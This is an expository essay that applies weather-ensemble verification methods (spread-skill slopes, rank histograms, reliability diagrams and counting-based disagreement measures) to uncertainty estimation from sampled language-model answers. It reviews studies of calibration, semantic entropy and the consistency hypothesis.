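In *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, Van Schaeybroeck (2015) relates error to spread without grouping cases. Errors scatter more widely as the spread increases, which makes a straight-line fit unreliable, but taking logarithms of both quantities fixes this. In Houtekamer's model, ln|error| = ln σ + ln|z|, so the scatter is the same at every spread and a perfect ensemble gives a line with a slope of 1. Van Schaeybroeck applied the method to ECMWF forecasts over Europe and found results consistent with a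 perfectly reliable ensemble at upper levels of the atmosphere and intermediate lead times.

The corresponding test for language models is to group answers by agreement share and compute each group's accuracy. With a small question set, these accuracies are very imprecise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so ten equal groups would contain about 20 each. If a group's true accuracy were 70%, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

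Grouping points by spread can reveal faults that don't show in the overall spread-skill ratio. In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing machine-learned weather model that gave single forecasts so that it produces ensembles. They divided map points into 14 groups by how the spread at each point compared with the map-wide average in the same forecast, then compared the spread with the root-mean-square error in each group.

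The ensemble's spread was generally too small relative to its error, so Walt and colleagues rescaled each member's departure from the ensemble mean. The scaling factors depended on the size of the weather features and the lead time, but not on the location or the weather situation. The team chose the factors using forecasts for 2021 and tested them on 2022. The correction brought the overall spread-skill ratio close to 1 and improved a standard score for the whole forecast distribution by up to 15%. But it did not change the slope of the curve of error against spread, and low spreads still underestimated the error.

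Walt and colleagues explain that multiplying all the spreads by the same factor moves the curve along the spread axis without changing its slope, which is true on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, doubling every variance would halve the slope. In either case, rescaling would not help us identify which forecasts are more uncertain.

### Why the slope is often below 1

Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, reduce the grouped comparison to one number, the spread-reliability slope. They sort the cases at a location into ten equal groups by ensemble variance, plot each group's average squared error, corrected for ensemble size, against its average variance, and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means that differences in variance match differences in squared error. With a slope of 0.62, a variance 100 units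 higher goes with a squared error only 62 units higher on average.

They applied this to ECMWF winter forecasts from late 2015 to early 2025, using the height of the 1000-hectopascal pressure surface 14 to 46 days ahead. Leaving out the first two weeks was important because spread and error both grow quickly in that period. Pooling those days would produce a positive slope even if spread could not distinguish between forecasts with the same lead time.

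With 50 members, the slope was 0.62 at a point in northern Europe and close to zero in parts of eastern Canada. Rupp and colleagues attribute such differences to sampling error, how much the true uncertainty varies, and how well the model represents that variation.

A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the variance, and this sampling error flattens the slope even if every member comes from the right distribution. The highest-spread group includes some forecasts whose members happened to scatter widely although the true uncertainty was moderate. Their errors are smaller than their spread suggests, which lowers the group's average error. The lowest-spread group includes some forecasts whose members happened to fall close together although the true uncertainty was larger, and their errors raise that group's average.

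The size of this effect follows from a standard result. If the members are normally distributed, the variance computed from M of them scatters around its true value σ² with a variance of 2σ⁴/(M − 1). A line fitted to a large set of cases then has the slope

Var(σ²) / (Var(σ²) + 2E[σ⁴]/(M − 1))

In Houtekamer's model, this equals v/(v + 2/(M − 1)), where v = 1 − exp(−4β²). A perfect ensemble would have these slopes:

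| β | 10 members | 50 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Sampling error matters most where the true uncertainty hardly varies, because random differences in the computed variance then obscure the real ones. Rupp and colleagues found this pattern in the ECMWF forecasts. With ten members, the slope was close to zero almost everywhere. Increasing the ensemble to 50 helped greatly in northern Europe but not in eastern Canada, where the spread stayed near its usual value in every forecast, though its average could still be correct.

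A model that exaggerates how much uncertainty changes with the weather situation also lowers the slope below 1, and one that understates those changes raises it above 1. To measure the effect of such faults, Rupp and colleagues repeated the analysis, treating one member of each ensemble as the truth. The average slope over the northern hemisphere was 0.395, almost the same as the 0.391 for the real atmosphere. On average, then, model faults explain very little of the shortfall from 1, although they matter more in some regions. In the formula above, this slope corresponds to a β of about 0.08 for 50 members. A slope of 1 is therefore the wrong target for an ensemble of this size, and the slope from this test is a fairer one.

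Too few forecasts, by contrast, can push the slope in either direction. Rupp and colleagues had only 181 forecasts with 100 members, and in some regions the slope came out above 1 or below zero.

Seasonal variation can also account for part of a good slope. At the northern European point, removing the seasonal cycle lowered the slope from 0.63 to 0.41. A test of agreement that pools easy and hard subjects could overstate skill in a similar way, because agreement might show only which subjects are hard, not which answers within a subject are doubtful.

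Averaging spread over time reduces its sampling error. The day-to-day changes in spread within a single forecast shrank as the ensemble grew, almost exactly as random noise would. When Rupp and colleagues averaged the spread over days 14 to 46, even ten-member ensembles could give a more reliable slope than larger ensembles did from daily values.

Drawing only a few samples from a language model has the same flattening effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers yes-or-no questions. On half the questions it gives one answer a probability of 0.9, and on the other half it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Five samples per question would give the following results.

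| Samples giving the majority answer | Agreement share | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 70% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 86% |

Accuracy rises by 32 points while the agreement share rises by 40, and the share is higher than the accuracy in every row. This mismatch comes entirely from having five samples, although someone looking only at this table might conclude that the model was overconfident.

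More samples improve the ranking of real answers. Del and colleagues found that the AUROC of the agreement share on GPQA Diamond rose from 0.663 with two samples to 0.733 with five and 0.754 with eight. Across their mathematics tasks, it averaged 0.706, 0.761 and 0.794 for the same sample counts. Part of the change may arise because adding samples can change the majority answer, and therefore the set of errors to be predicted. A low AUROC from two or three samples is weak evidence against agreement as a signal. With two samples, the share can only be 0.5 or 1, so many right and wrong answers tie.

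## What do rank histograms show, and can they be drawn for language models?

Forecasters use a rank histogram, or Talagrand diagram, to test whether the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble. It records where the truth falls among the members. This test is more direct than comparing spread with error, because the two can match even when the truth doesn't behave like another member.

### Counting where the truth falls

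For each case, the forecaster sorts the M members from lowest to highest. The truth can then fall in any of M + 1 places: below all the members, between two neighbours, or above them all. If five members forecast 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 °C and the thermometer reads 13 °C, the truth falls in the sixth place. The forecaster repeats this over many cases and plots how often the truth fell in each place.

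If the truth and the members are exchangeable, the truth is equally likely to take any rank among them, so the histogram is flat. With ten members, the truth should lie outside the ensemble in 2 cases out of 11, or about 18%. With ECMWF's 51 members, it should lie outside in 2 out of 52, or about 4%.

Each common fault has a typical shape. The percentages below are for ten members, when both the members and the truth follow normal distributions.

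| Ensemble | Shape | Truth below all ten | Truth above all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Flat | 9% | 9% |
| Half the right spread | U | 23% | 23% |
| Twice the right spread | Dome | 2% | 2% |
| Right spread (2 °C), but 1.5 °C too warm | Tilt, higher on the left | 25% | 2% |

Real ensembles often combine these faults. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues examined a ten-member ensemble's two-day forecasts of temperature and wind at 90 American weather stations, using 1,387 cases from 1987 to 2005. Most of the histograms were tilted U shapes. *SimCast-S2S* (2026) found U shapes in rainfall forecasts made several weeks ahead by both its own machine-learned model and ECMWF's ensemble.

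Ties between the truth and ensemble members can distort a rank histogram. Walt and colleagues define the truth's place by counting the members strictly below it, so a dry day always goes in the lowest place, even if half the members also forecast no rain. *RainAtlas* (2026), a rainfall dataset paper, warns that such ties produce a false L shape. One remedy is to break ties at random, so that a truth equal to k members is equally likely to take any of k + 1 places. Language models often repeat the same number, so a histogram of their answers would need random tie-breaking too.

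### How the shape can mislead

In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill warned that a flat histogram can come from an unreliable ensemble. His example is a forecaster who gets every forecast wrong but still has an almost flat histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give the numbers. Each day's true temperature, say, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The forecaster picks one of three faulty distributions at random, and the truth lands in its outer tenths this often:

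| Forecast | Truth in the lowest tenth | Truth in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C too warm | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 °C too cold | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Unbiased, but with a standard deviation of 1.3 °C | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Average of the three | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The two biased forecasts together produce too many cases at the ends of the histogram, and the wide one produces too few. These errors nearly cancel, so the combined cumulative frequencies differ from those of a flat histogram by at most 0.0032. The histogram looked uniform when Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases.

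A flat histogram can also come from a forecast that is reliable but not very useful. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who issues the long-term distribution of temperatures every day. This forecaster's histogram is exactly flat, although the forecasts cannot distinguish a warm day from a cold one.

The U shape is also ambiguous, because bias can produce it. Suppose an ensemble has the right spread but runs 1.5 °C too warm in summer and 1.5 °C too cold in winter, as in the last row of the first table and its mirror image. Over the year, the truth falls outside the range of the ten members on about 27% of days, equally often above and below it. Widening the ensemble would be the wrong fix, as it is when bias lowers the spread-skill ratio.

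Observation errors can also produce a U shape. Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, simulated 60,000 ensemble forecasts with exactly the right spread for a simple chaotic system. The histogram was nearly flat until they added a small random error to the true values, which made it strongly U-shaped, much like the histogram of an ensemble with too little spread. Adding noise of the same size to the ensemble members made the histogram flat again.

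Saetra and colleagues then checked ECMWF's ocean wave forecasts against buoys. In the three-day forecasts, more than 25% of the observations fell in the two outermost ranks, where about 4% would be expected. Adding the estimated observation error to the members reduced that share to below 10%. Most of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from measurement error.

Hamill also cautions that a significance test needs cases far enough apart in time and space to be independent. Marzban and colleagues illustrate the problem by simulating forecasts and observations from the same distribution, with each value correlated with the previous one. One run of 1,000 cases produced a clearly tilted histogram, although the forecasts had no bias. Twenty runs together were consistent with a flat histogram.

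### Separate histograms for groups of cases

Separate histograms for the warm, cold and wide forecasts of Hamill's forecaster would not be flat. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, recommends grouping forecasts because a reliable forecast should have a flat histogram in every group, not only overall. Bröcker grouped medium-range temperature forecasts by expected score, meaning the score each would get on average if its own probabilities were correct. The forecasts with the best expected scores were the least reliable, and appeared to be both biased and too narrow.

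However, Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012) show in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* that even a perfect ensemble can have uneven histograms within groups if the groups depend on the members themselves. Suppose that two members and the truth are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Overall, the truth lies between the members one time in three, as a flat histogram requires. When the members are 0.1 apart, it lies between them one time in ten. A histogram for close pairs would therefore be U-shaped, and the ensemble would wrongly seem overconfident whenever its members agreed.

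Grouping by season or by the starting weather avoids this. With language models, sorting questions by how closely the sampled numbers agree would create the same artefact. An analyst with 30 samples per question could instead use 15 to sort the questions and rank the truth among the other 15.

### Numerical answers from language models

Rank histograms work directly for estimates, dates and forecast quantities, because numbers have an order. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how often the truth lies inside the range of a model's sampled numbers, so the available evidence is indirect.

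Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation questions, 30 times each. They published average errors but not the ranges of the answers. We can still tell when all 30 answers missed on the same side, because the average error of the single answers then equals the error of their mean, and is otherwise larger.

The two errors were equal in only one of the 24 pairings of a model with a question. In that pairing, Claude's estimates of a company's average share price in 2024 had a mean of $143 and a standard deviation of under $7, while the true figure was about $185. The truth therefore lay inside the range of the samples in the other 23 pairings. If the truth were exchangeable with the samples, it would lie inside their range 29 times in 31, or in about 22 of the 24 pairings.

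This is weak evidence that the samples vary enough, because there were only eight questions and a range of 30 answers can contain the truth even when most of them are far off. In a sound ensemble, the ratio of the root-mean-square error of the mean to the standard deviation of the samples would be about 1. It was about 0.8 for GPT-5, 0.9 for Gemini and 2.5 for Claude. Claude's ratio falls to 1.3 without the share price that it missed completely. The typical answer of all three models was also too low on both share-price questions. If this shared bias were common, it would tilt a histogram.

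Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe how to measure coverage from repeated samples but decided against it because of the cost. Instead, they used the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, assigned to possible answers. The answers were powers of ten. For example, the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania is about 10¹³. Each probability is roughly the share of a very large number of direct answers that would give that power of ten. They collected the most probable answers until their total probability passed a target, then checked whether the set contained the truth. They also asked the model to state its own intervals.

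| Target | Sets built from the model's probabilities | Intervals the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 63% |
| 95% | 89% | 59% |
| 99% | 90% | 64% |

The sets were only slightly too narrow at the 90% target, but at 99% they missed the truth about ten times as often as they should have. The model therefore gave far too little probability to unlikely answers, which would appear as a U shape in a rank histogram with many samples.

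Most other measurements test intervals that a model states in a single answer, which are not ensembles. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 quantities from the news that were still unknown when the models were trained. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2.

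Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Some of this drop could occur even if the intervals were sound, because grouping questions by their true values has the same effect as picking days of extreme weather. It is more informative to group questions by how many rounds of searching the models did before answering. Coverage fell from about 86% after one round to 65% after five, probably because the models searched longer on harder questions.

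Sampling a model's answers may give a more realistic range than asking it for an interval. In Brenne and Meske's study, the stated 90% intervals contained the truth 74% of the time for GPT-5, 54% for Gemini and 66% for Claude, while the range of sampled answers nearly always contained it. Epstein and colleagues' results suggest the same. Neither study replaces counting ranks over several hundred questions.

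Some published coverage figures measure how well a method predicts a model's answers, not whether those answers are right. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), coverage is the share of a model's own samples that fall inside a predicted interval, and the results are close to the 90% target.

Rank histograms can also mislead when the cases depend on one another. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) had older models estimate Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state and Washington, D.C. They used the median of up to 30 samples and found an overall bias towards the Democrats. In a rank histogram, such a bias would put the true share low among the samples too often. But the 51 results come from one election, so a single misjudgement of the national mood could affect them all.

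### Reliability diagrams for unordered answers

Most answers have no order, and sorting them alphabetically would produce a histogram with no meaning.

Meteorologists have a similar problem when they forecast several quantities at once. *Forecast evaluation I* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) describes reducing the truth and each ensemble member to a single number, then ranking those numbers and breaking ties at random. For a language model, the number for each answer, including the true one, could be how many of the others match it. The histogram would again be flat if the truth were exchangeable with the samples, but too few of an overconfident model's samples would match the true answers.

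The simpler substitute is a reliability diagram, which tests forecasts of a yes-or-no event. The forecaster groups the cases by forecast probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. For a language model, the diagram plots the accuracy of the majority answer against the share of samples that gave that answer, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

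A reliability diagram can reveal a fault that a rank histogram misses. Saetra and colleagues drew the ensemble members and the truth from the same random noise. The rank histogram was almost flat, but the reliability diagram showed that the event was equally likely whatever probability the ensemble gave, so the forecasts had no skill.

But a reliability diagram for the majority answer doesn't show how the remaining samples are distributed. As in the earlier 1,000-question example, the points can lie on the diagonal even if, whenever the majority answer is wrong, none of the samples is correct. Bröcker makes the related point that a weather forecast's reliability for each yes-or-no event separately is a weaker condition than its reliability for the whole distribution.

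The diagram also doesn't show the direction of error, whereas a rank histogram tilts when forecasts have a warm bias. The diagram's shape depends on the number of samples as well. With only five per question, even a perfectly calibrated model can fall below the diagonal, but a sound ensemble has a flat rank histogram however few members it has.

### Errors in the reference answers

A wrong reference answer affects the test much as a faulty thermometer does. Suppose that 3% of the references are wrong and that the model never gives the same wrong answer. If the model is right on 98% of the questions where all its samples agree, its measured accuracy there will be 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, so its apparent error rate rises from 2% to about 5%. Where the model is right half the time, measured accuracy falls only from 50% to 48.5%.

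The distortion is therefore worst where agreement is most trustworthy. Saetra and colleagues similarly found that observation errors in weather forecasting matter most at short range, when forecast errors are still small. Strong models also make few errors on easy questions, so an analyst could mistake errors in the reference answers for overconfidence.

Errors in the reference answers can also make a model look better than it is. If the reference and the model repeat the same popular misconception, the test counts a wrong answer as right. The noise that Saetra and colleagues added to the observations was independent of the forecasts, so their correction would not help here.

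For numerical answers, an analyst can copy that correction by adding noise to the samples if the size of the reference error is known. Chuang and colleagues asked models how many marbles, sweets or coins fit in various containers, and measured each true answer by hand three times, which gives some idea of the error. Brenne and Meske's reference figure of $450 billion for rebuilding the New York subway is itself an estimate, so its place among the samples means little. For unordered answers, the equivalent is to have experts recheck a random selection of references, as well as those that every sample contradicts, and to estimate the error rate from the random selection alone.

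## Which measure of disagreement tracks error best?

Unordered answers have no standard deviation, so people who sample language models count matching answers instead. Around 2000, weather forecasters sorted their forecasts into categories and tested very similar counts. The best measure depended on the kind of error they wanted to predict.

### Counting the members that agree

Toth, Zhu and Marchok (2000), in *On the Ability of Ensembles to Distinguish Between Forecasts*, studied the American centre's ensemble between March and May 1997. They used the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface at points across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. At each point they divided the possible heights into ten bins, each equally likely in the long-term record. They sorted 14 members into the bins and took the bin with the most members as the forecast. A forecast succeeded if the actual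 height fell in that bin, which would happen 10% of the time by chance.

The weather counterpart of the agreement share is the share of ensemble members in the fullest bin. Toth and colleagues compared the 10–15% of cases where this share was highest with the 10–15% where it was lowest. The last column gives the success rate of the centre's single high-resolution forecast over all cases.

| Lead time | Most agreement | Least agreement | Single forecast, all cases |
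|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 92% | 36% | 65% |
| 4 days | 71% | 17% | 34% |
| 12 days | 35% | 11% | 15% |

One-day forecasts with the least agreement were about as reliable as an ordinary four-day forecast, and so were 12-day forecasts with the most agreement.

Counting in bins also corrects for differences in climate, because the bins are wider where the weather varies more. Without this correction, a given spread can mean different things in different places and seasons, and spread tends to be larger when the forecast is for unusual weather.

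### Six measures at German weather stations

Ziehmann (2001), in *Skill prediction of local weather forecasts based on the ECMWF ensemble*, used two years of 50-member forecasts for 30 German stations. The detailed comparison is for temperatures in Dresden, again with ten equally likely bins. If fᵢ is the fraction of members in bin i, the six measures were:

- the mode population, which is the number of members in the fullest bin
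- the entropy, −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ
- the bin spread, which is the average distance, in bins, between a member and the fullest bin
- the number of bins with at least one member
- the ordinary standard deviation
- the number of clusters into which ECMWF grouped its forecasts of the weather pattern over western and central Europe

For each measure, Ziehmann compared the tenth of forecasts with the most agreement with the tenth with the least. Mode population, entropy and bin spread separated good forecasts from poor ones about equally well. The number of occupied bins was less useful, and the standard deviation seemed less useful still. The number of clusters was almost useless, perhaps because it described the air pressure over half a continent rather than the temperature in one city.

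In five-day forecasts, the truth fell in the fullest bin 28% of the time on average, but about 45% of the time in the tenth of cases where that bin held the most members (more than 35 of 50). Low agreement was less informative than high agreement. Toth and colleagues explain that a large spread limits how big the error is likely to be but does not make a big error certain, because the analysis may happen to be accurate that day.

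The comparison was somewhat unfair to the standard deviation, because Ziehmann did not adjust it for the season, whereas the bins changed from month to month. Ziehmann notes that adjusting it might change the result.

Ziehmann also repeated the test with a randomly drawn member in place of the observation. The order of the measures hardly changed, and mode population performed best. This is expected in theory, because when the truth behaves like another member, the share of members in the fullest bin equals the probability that the truth falls in that bin, while entropy only approximates it. For language models, the agreement share has the same advantage over entropy if the correct answer behaves like another sampled answer.

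Real forecasts did not always follow this order. For wind speed, every measure did worse, and bin spread was the best at most lead times. When Ziehmann used the ensemble to judge a separate high-resolution forecast, entropy was slightly better than mode population.

### Why counts beat variance when outcomes are right or wrong

Grimit and Mass compared the measures in a simulation, so the quality of a weather model would not affect the results. They generated 10,000 cases from Houtekamer's model with β = 0.5, each with 50 members and a truth drawn from the same distribution. They grouped the cases by one measure at a time and used each group's record to predict whether the truth would fall in the forecast bin and how large the error of the ensemble mean would be.

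The table gives skill scores, which are 0 if the measure adds nothing to the overall record and 1 if the predictions are perfect. Predictions of success or failure are given the Brier skill score, which compares the squared errors of predicted probabilities. For predictions of the size of the error, the score compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome.

| Basis of the prediction | Success or failure | Size of the error |
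|---|---|---|
| Share in the fullest bin | 0.103 | 0.012 |
| Entropy | 0.095 | 0.017 |
| Variance | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| The ensemble's full distribution | 0.164 | 0.060 |

Variance was by far the worst of the three measures for predicting success and the best for predicting the size of the error. The edges of the bins help explain this. Suppose each bin is twice as wide as the ensemble's standard deviation. If the ensemble is centred on a bin, 68% of its members fall inside that bin. If it is centred on the edge between two bins, only 48% fall in each. The counts differ between these cases, but the variance is the same. The edges don't affect the size of the error, and sorting members into bins discards information about it.

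Most answers from language models are either right or wrong, so measures based on counts, such as the mode share and entropy, are the natural choice. Variance may be better for numerical estimates where being close is good enough. Grimit and Mass also warn that in a small ensemble the mode share and entropy can take only a few values, which makes it hard to distinguish cases with them.

### Four measures for sampled answers

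Suppose that n samples fall into k distinct meanings, that nᵢ samples have meaning i, and that pᵢ = nᵢ/n. The four main measures are:

- agreement share = the largest pᵢ
- semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
- number of distinct meanings = k
- average pairwise similarity = the sum of s(a, b) over all pairs of samples, divided by n(n − 1)/2

Here s(a, b) is the similarity of samples a and b. If s is 1 when two samples have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the average is the fraction of pairs that match. One minus the chance of a match is the quadratic entropy. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *UMPIRE* for small numbers of samples because very rare answers affect it less than they affect ordinary entropy.

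The original semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty*, weighted each meaning by the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled texts. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues also used a version that needs only the number of samples with each meaning, because many commercial models do not reveal probabilities. The choice seems to matter little. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, the two versions' AUROCs differ by at most 0.013 on five question sets with Falcon-7B, an older model.

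The first row below is the earlier Launcelot Gobbo example, in which six sampled answers were Shylock, three were Bassanio and one was Jessica. The other two rows are alternative sets of ten answers.

| Samples per meaning | Agreement share | Semantic entropy | Distinct meanings | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 5 | 0.33 |
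| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.44 |

The measures rank these sets differently. If the correct answer were drawn at random in the same proportions as the sampled answers, the most common answer would be right 60% of the time in the first two sets, and either answer would be right 50% of the time in the even split. Only the agreement share reflects this difference. The other three measures all rank the even split as the most certain because it contains only two answers.

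Mode population and entropy rarely conflicted in Ziehmann's temperature forecasts because few ensembles had two nearly equal peaks far apart. This is probably why the two measures performed so similarly. A language model's samples may split nearly evenly between two answers more often, which would make the choice of measure matter more.

The software can also use graded similarities instead of only 0 and 1. If it converted the answers into vectors and gave any two different characters a similarity of 0.5, the average for the Gobbo samples would rise from 0.40 to 0.70. Because the average depends on the tool that compares the answers, comparing averages from different tools means little.

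### Errors in grouping

All the counts depend on grouping the answers correctly. In the Gobbo example, separating "Shylock" from "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" would lower the agreement share to 0.40, raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28, and lower the fraction of matching pairs from 0.40 to 0.22. Wrongly merging Shylock with Bassanio would raise the agreement share to 0.90 and lower the entropy to 0.33.

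Graded similarity avoids an all-or-nothing decision but can miss contradictions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that two answers may have similar vectors and still conflict on a name, a date or a quantity. A model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another is better suited to find such conflicts.

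### Long answers with many claims

Grouping whole answers works poorly when the answers are long. If two samples each make 20 claims, and each pair of corresponding claims matches independently with probability 0.95, all 20 pairs match only 36% of the time. Most long answers would therefore form their own groups, and the entropy would be high even if nearly every claim were right.

The alternative is to measure agreement claim by claim, much as Toth and colleagues counted ensemble members separately at every point on the map. Wang and Zhang describe several methods that do this. SelfCheckGPT takes each sentence of the chosen answer and averages how strongly the other samples contradict it. LUQ-Atomic first splits the answers into single facts. Another method draws a graph that links each claim to the samples that support it, and treats claims far from the graph's centre as doubtful.

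Claims that the other samples don't mention are hard for these methods to handle, because omitting a claim neither supports nor contradicts it. The SelfCheckGPT formula that Wang and Zhang give compares only the scores for "implies" and "contradicts", leaving out "neutral", so a sample that never mentions a claim still counts for or against it. Their experiments used question sets with short answers, so the results below do not show which method is best for long answers.

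### Few samples

Small samples usually make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose that a model gives each of two answers half the time. The measures would have these average values:

| Samples | Agreement share | Semantic entropy | Distinct meanings | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1.94 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
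| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.50 |

With few samples, the estimated entropy tends to be too low and the agreement share too high. The fraction of matching pairs is unbiased but varies a lot from one small set to the next. The bias in entropy is worse when a model has many possible answers. Ten samples can't give an entropy above 2.30, even if the model chooses among 100 equally likely answers and the true entropy is 4.61. Because the bias depends on the number of samples, a cut-off chosen for ten samples will be wrong for five.

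*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* accounts for meanings missing from the samples with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If f₁ meanings appear only once among n samples, the estimated coverage is 1 − f₁/n. Dividing the observed number of meanings by the coverage gives an estimate of the total. For the Gobbo samples this is 3/0.9 ≈ 3.3. For the set with one answer given six times and four others given once each, it is 5/0.6 ≈ 8.3, because so many answers that appear only once suggest that further sampling would find new ones. A standard entropy correction that uses the same coverage raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 for the Gobbo samples and from 1.23 to 1.84 for the other set.

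The paper's own correction also accounts for graded similarities. With ten samples, it came closer than the usual formula to an estimate from 100 samples for all five models on all four question sets. For Gemma-2-9B on BioASQ, a biomedical question set, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.64 to 0.78. *SENECA* (2026) also treats estimating entropy from few samples as a problem of estimating the probability of answers that have not yet appeared.

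Errors in grouping the answers can hide this bias, because groups that are too narrow raise the entropy estimate and may cancel the underestimate from having few samples. Correcting only one of the two errors could then make the estimate worse.

### Comparisons on language models

In one of the broadest recent comparisons, Wang and Zhang tested 11 sampling measures with four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on 500 questions from each of three open-ended question sets. For most measures, they drew five samples per question at a temperature of 1. They used each measure to predict whether a separate low-temperature answer, the same one for all measures, was right. The table shows average AUROCs for five measures similar to those above.

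| Measure | What it computes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | How strongly the samples contradict the chosen answer | 0.783 |
| Degree matrix | How strongly pairs of samples imply each other | 0.782 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | A graded version of the number of meanings | 0.776 |
| Embedding similarity | Average similarity of the answers' vectors | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy of the counts | 0.761 |

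All 11 average AUROCs were between 0.756 and 0.783, while the AUROC of semantic entropy alone ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model and question set. The choice of measure therefore mattered less than the choice of model and questions. Small differences within a single test are also unreliable. GPT-5-mini got only about 60 of the 500 TriviaQA questions wrong, so its AUROC there has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04.

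Ties, which graded measures break, probably explain part of semantic entropy's disadvantage. With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values, so many right and wrong answers receive the same score. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also reports that semantic entropy's values often cluster around a few points.

Semantic entropy also gives each question one score, whichever answer the system returns. If nine of ten samples give Shylock but the low-temperature answer is Bassanio, the entropy is low even though those nine contradict the answer. SelfCheckGPT would detect the conflict. Toth and colleagues had the same problem when the forecast was the ensemble mean rather than the bin with the most members, and they solved it by counting the members in the bin containing the mean.

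Estimates of the number of meanings also do well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* found that only three measures could plausibly rank first, given the uncertainty in each AUROC. Two were corrected or graded versions of the number of meanings. The third, kernel language entropy, computes an entropy from graded similarities without forming separate groups. The plain count of meanings was not among the three, which agrees with Ziehmann's middling result for the number of occupied bins.

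Semantic entropy does not always improve on simple voting. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested both on a multimodal Gemini model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.588, close to that of the agreement share, and neither it nor the number of meanings added anything useful. On audio questions, the agreement share did worse than guessing, but two measures of how widely the answers' vectors scatter reached about 0.67. Graded similarity can therefore contain information that the votes lack. On another benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports similar scores for semantic entropy (0.595) and pairwise consistency (0.579).

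### Testing the consistency hypothesis

All these measures assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, call this the consistency hypothesis and test three versions of it:

- A right answer is more similar to other right answers than a wrong answer is to right ones.
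- Right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- A right answer is more similar to all the other samples, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only the last version is directly useful in practice, because it doesn't require knowing which samples are right. Xiao and colleagues drew 30 samples per question, five at each of six temperatures, on eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries. All three versions held on average on every dataset.

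The evidence for individual questions was weaker. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Xiao and colleagues had to pool about five questions at a time before a significance test confirmed the last version in 60% of the groups. Even that percentage may be too high, because the test treats pairs of samples as independent. Each sample belongs to many pairs, so chance differences look more significant than they are.

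Xiao and colleagues then used each answer's average word overlap with the other samples as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.82 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. Their grading method may have raised these scores, because they counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. A correct but long-winded answer could fail that test and also have little overlap with the other samples. The database query results avoid this problem because the researchers checked those answers by running the queries. The AUROC for these was 0.74 with the ordinary average and 0.76 with a geometric or harmonic mean, both of which give more weight to low similarities.

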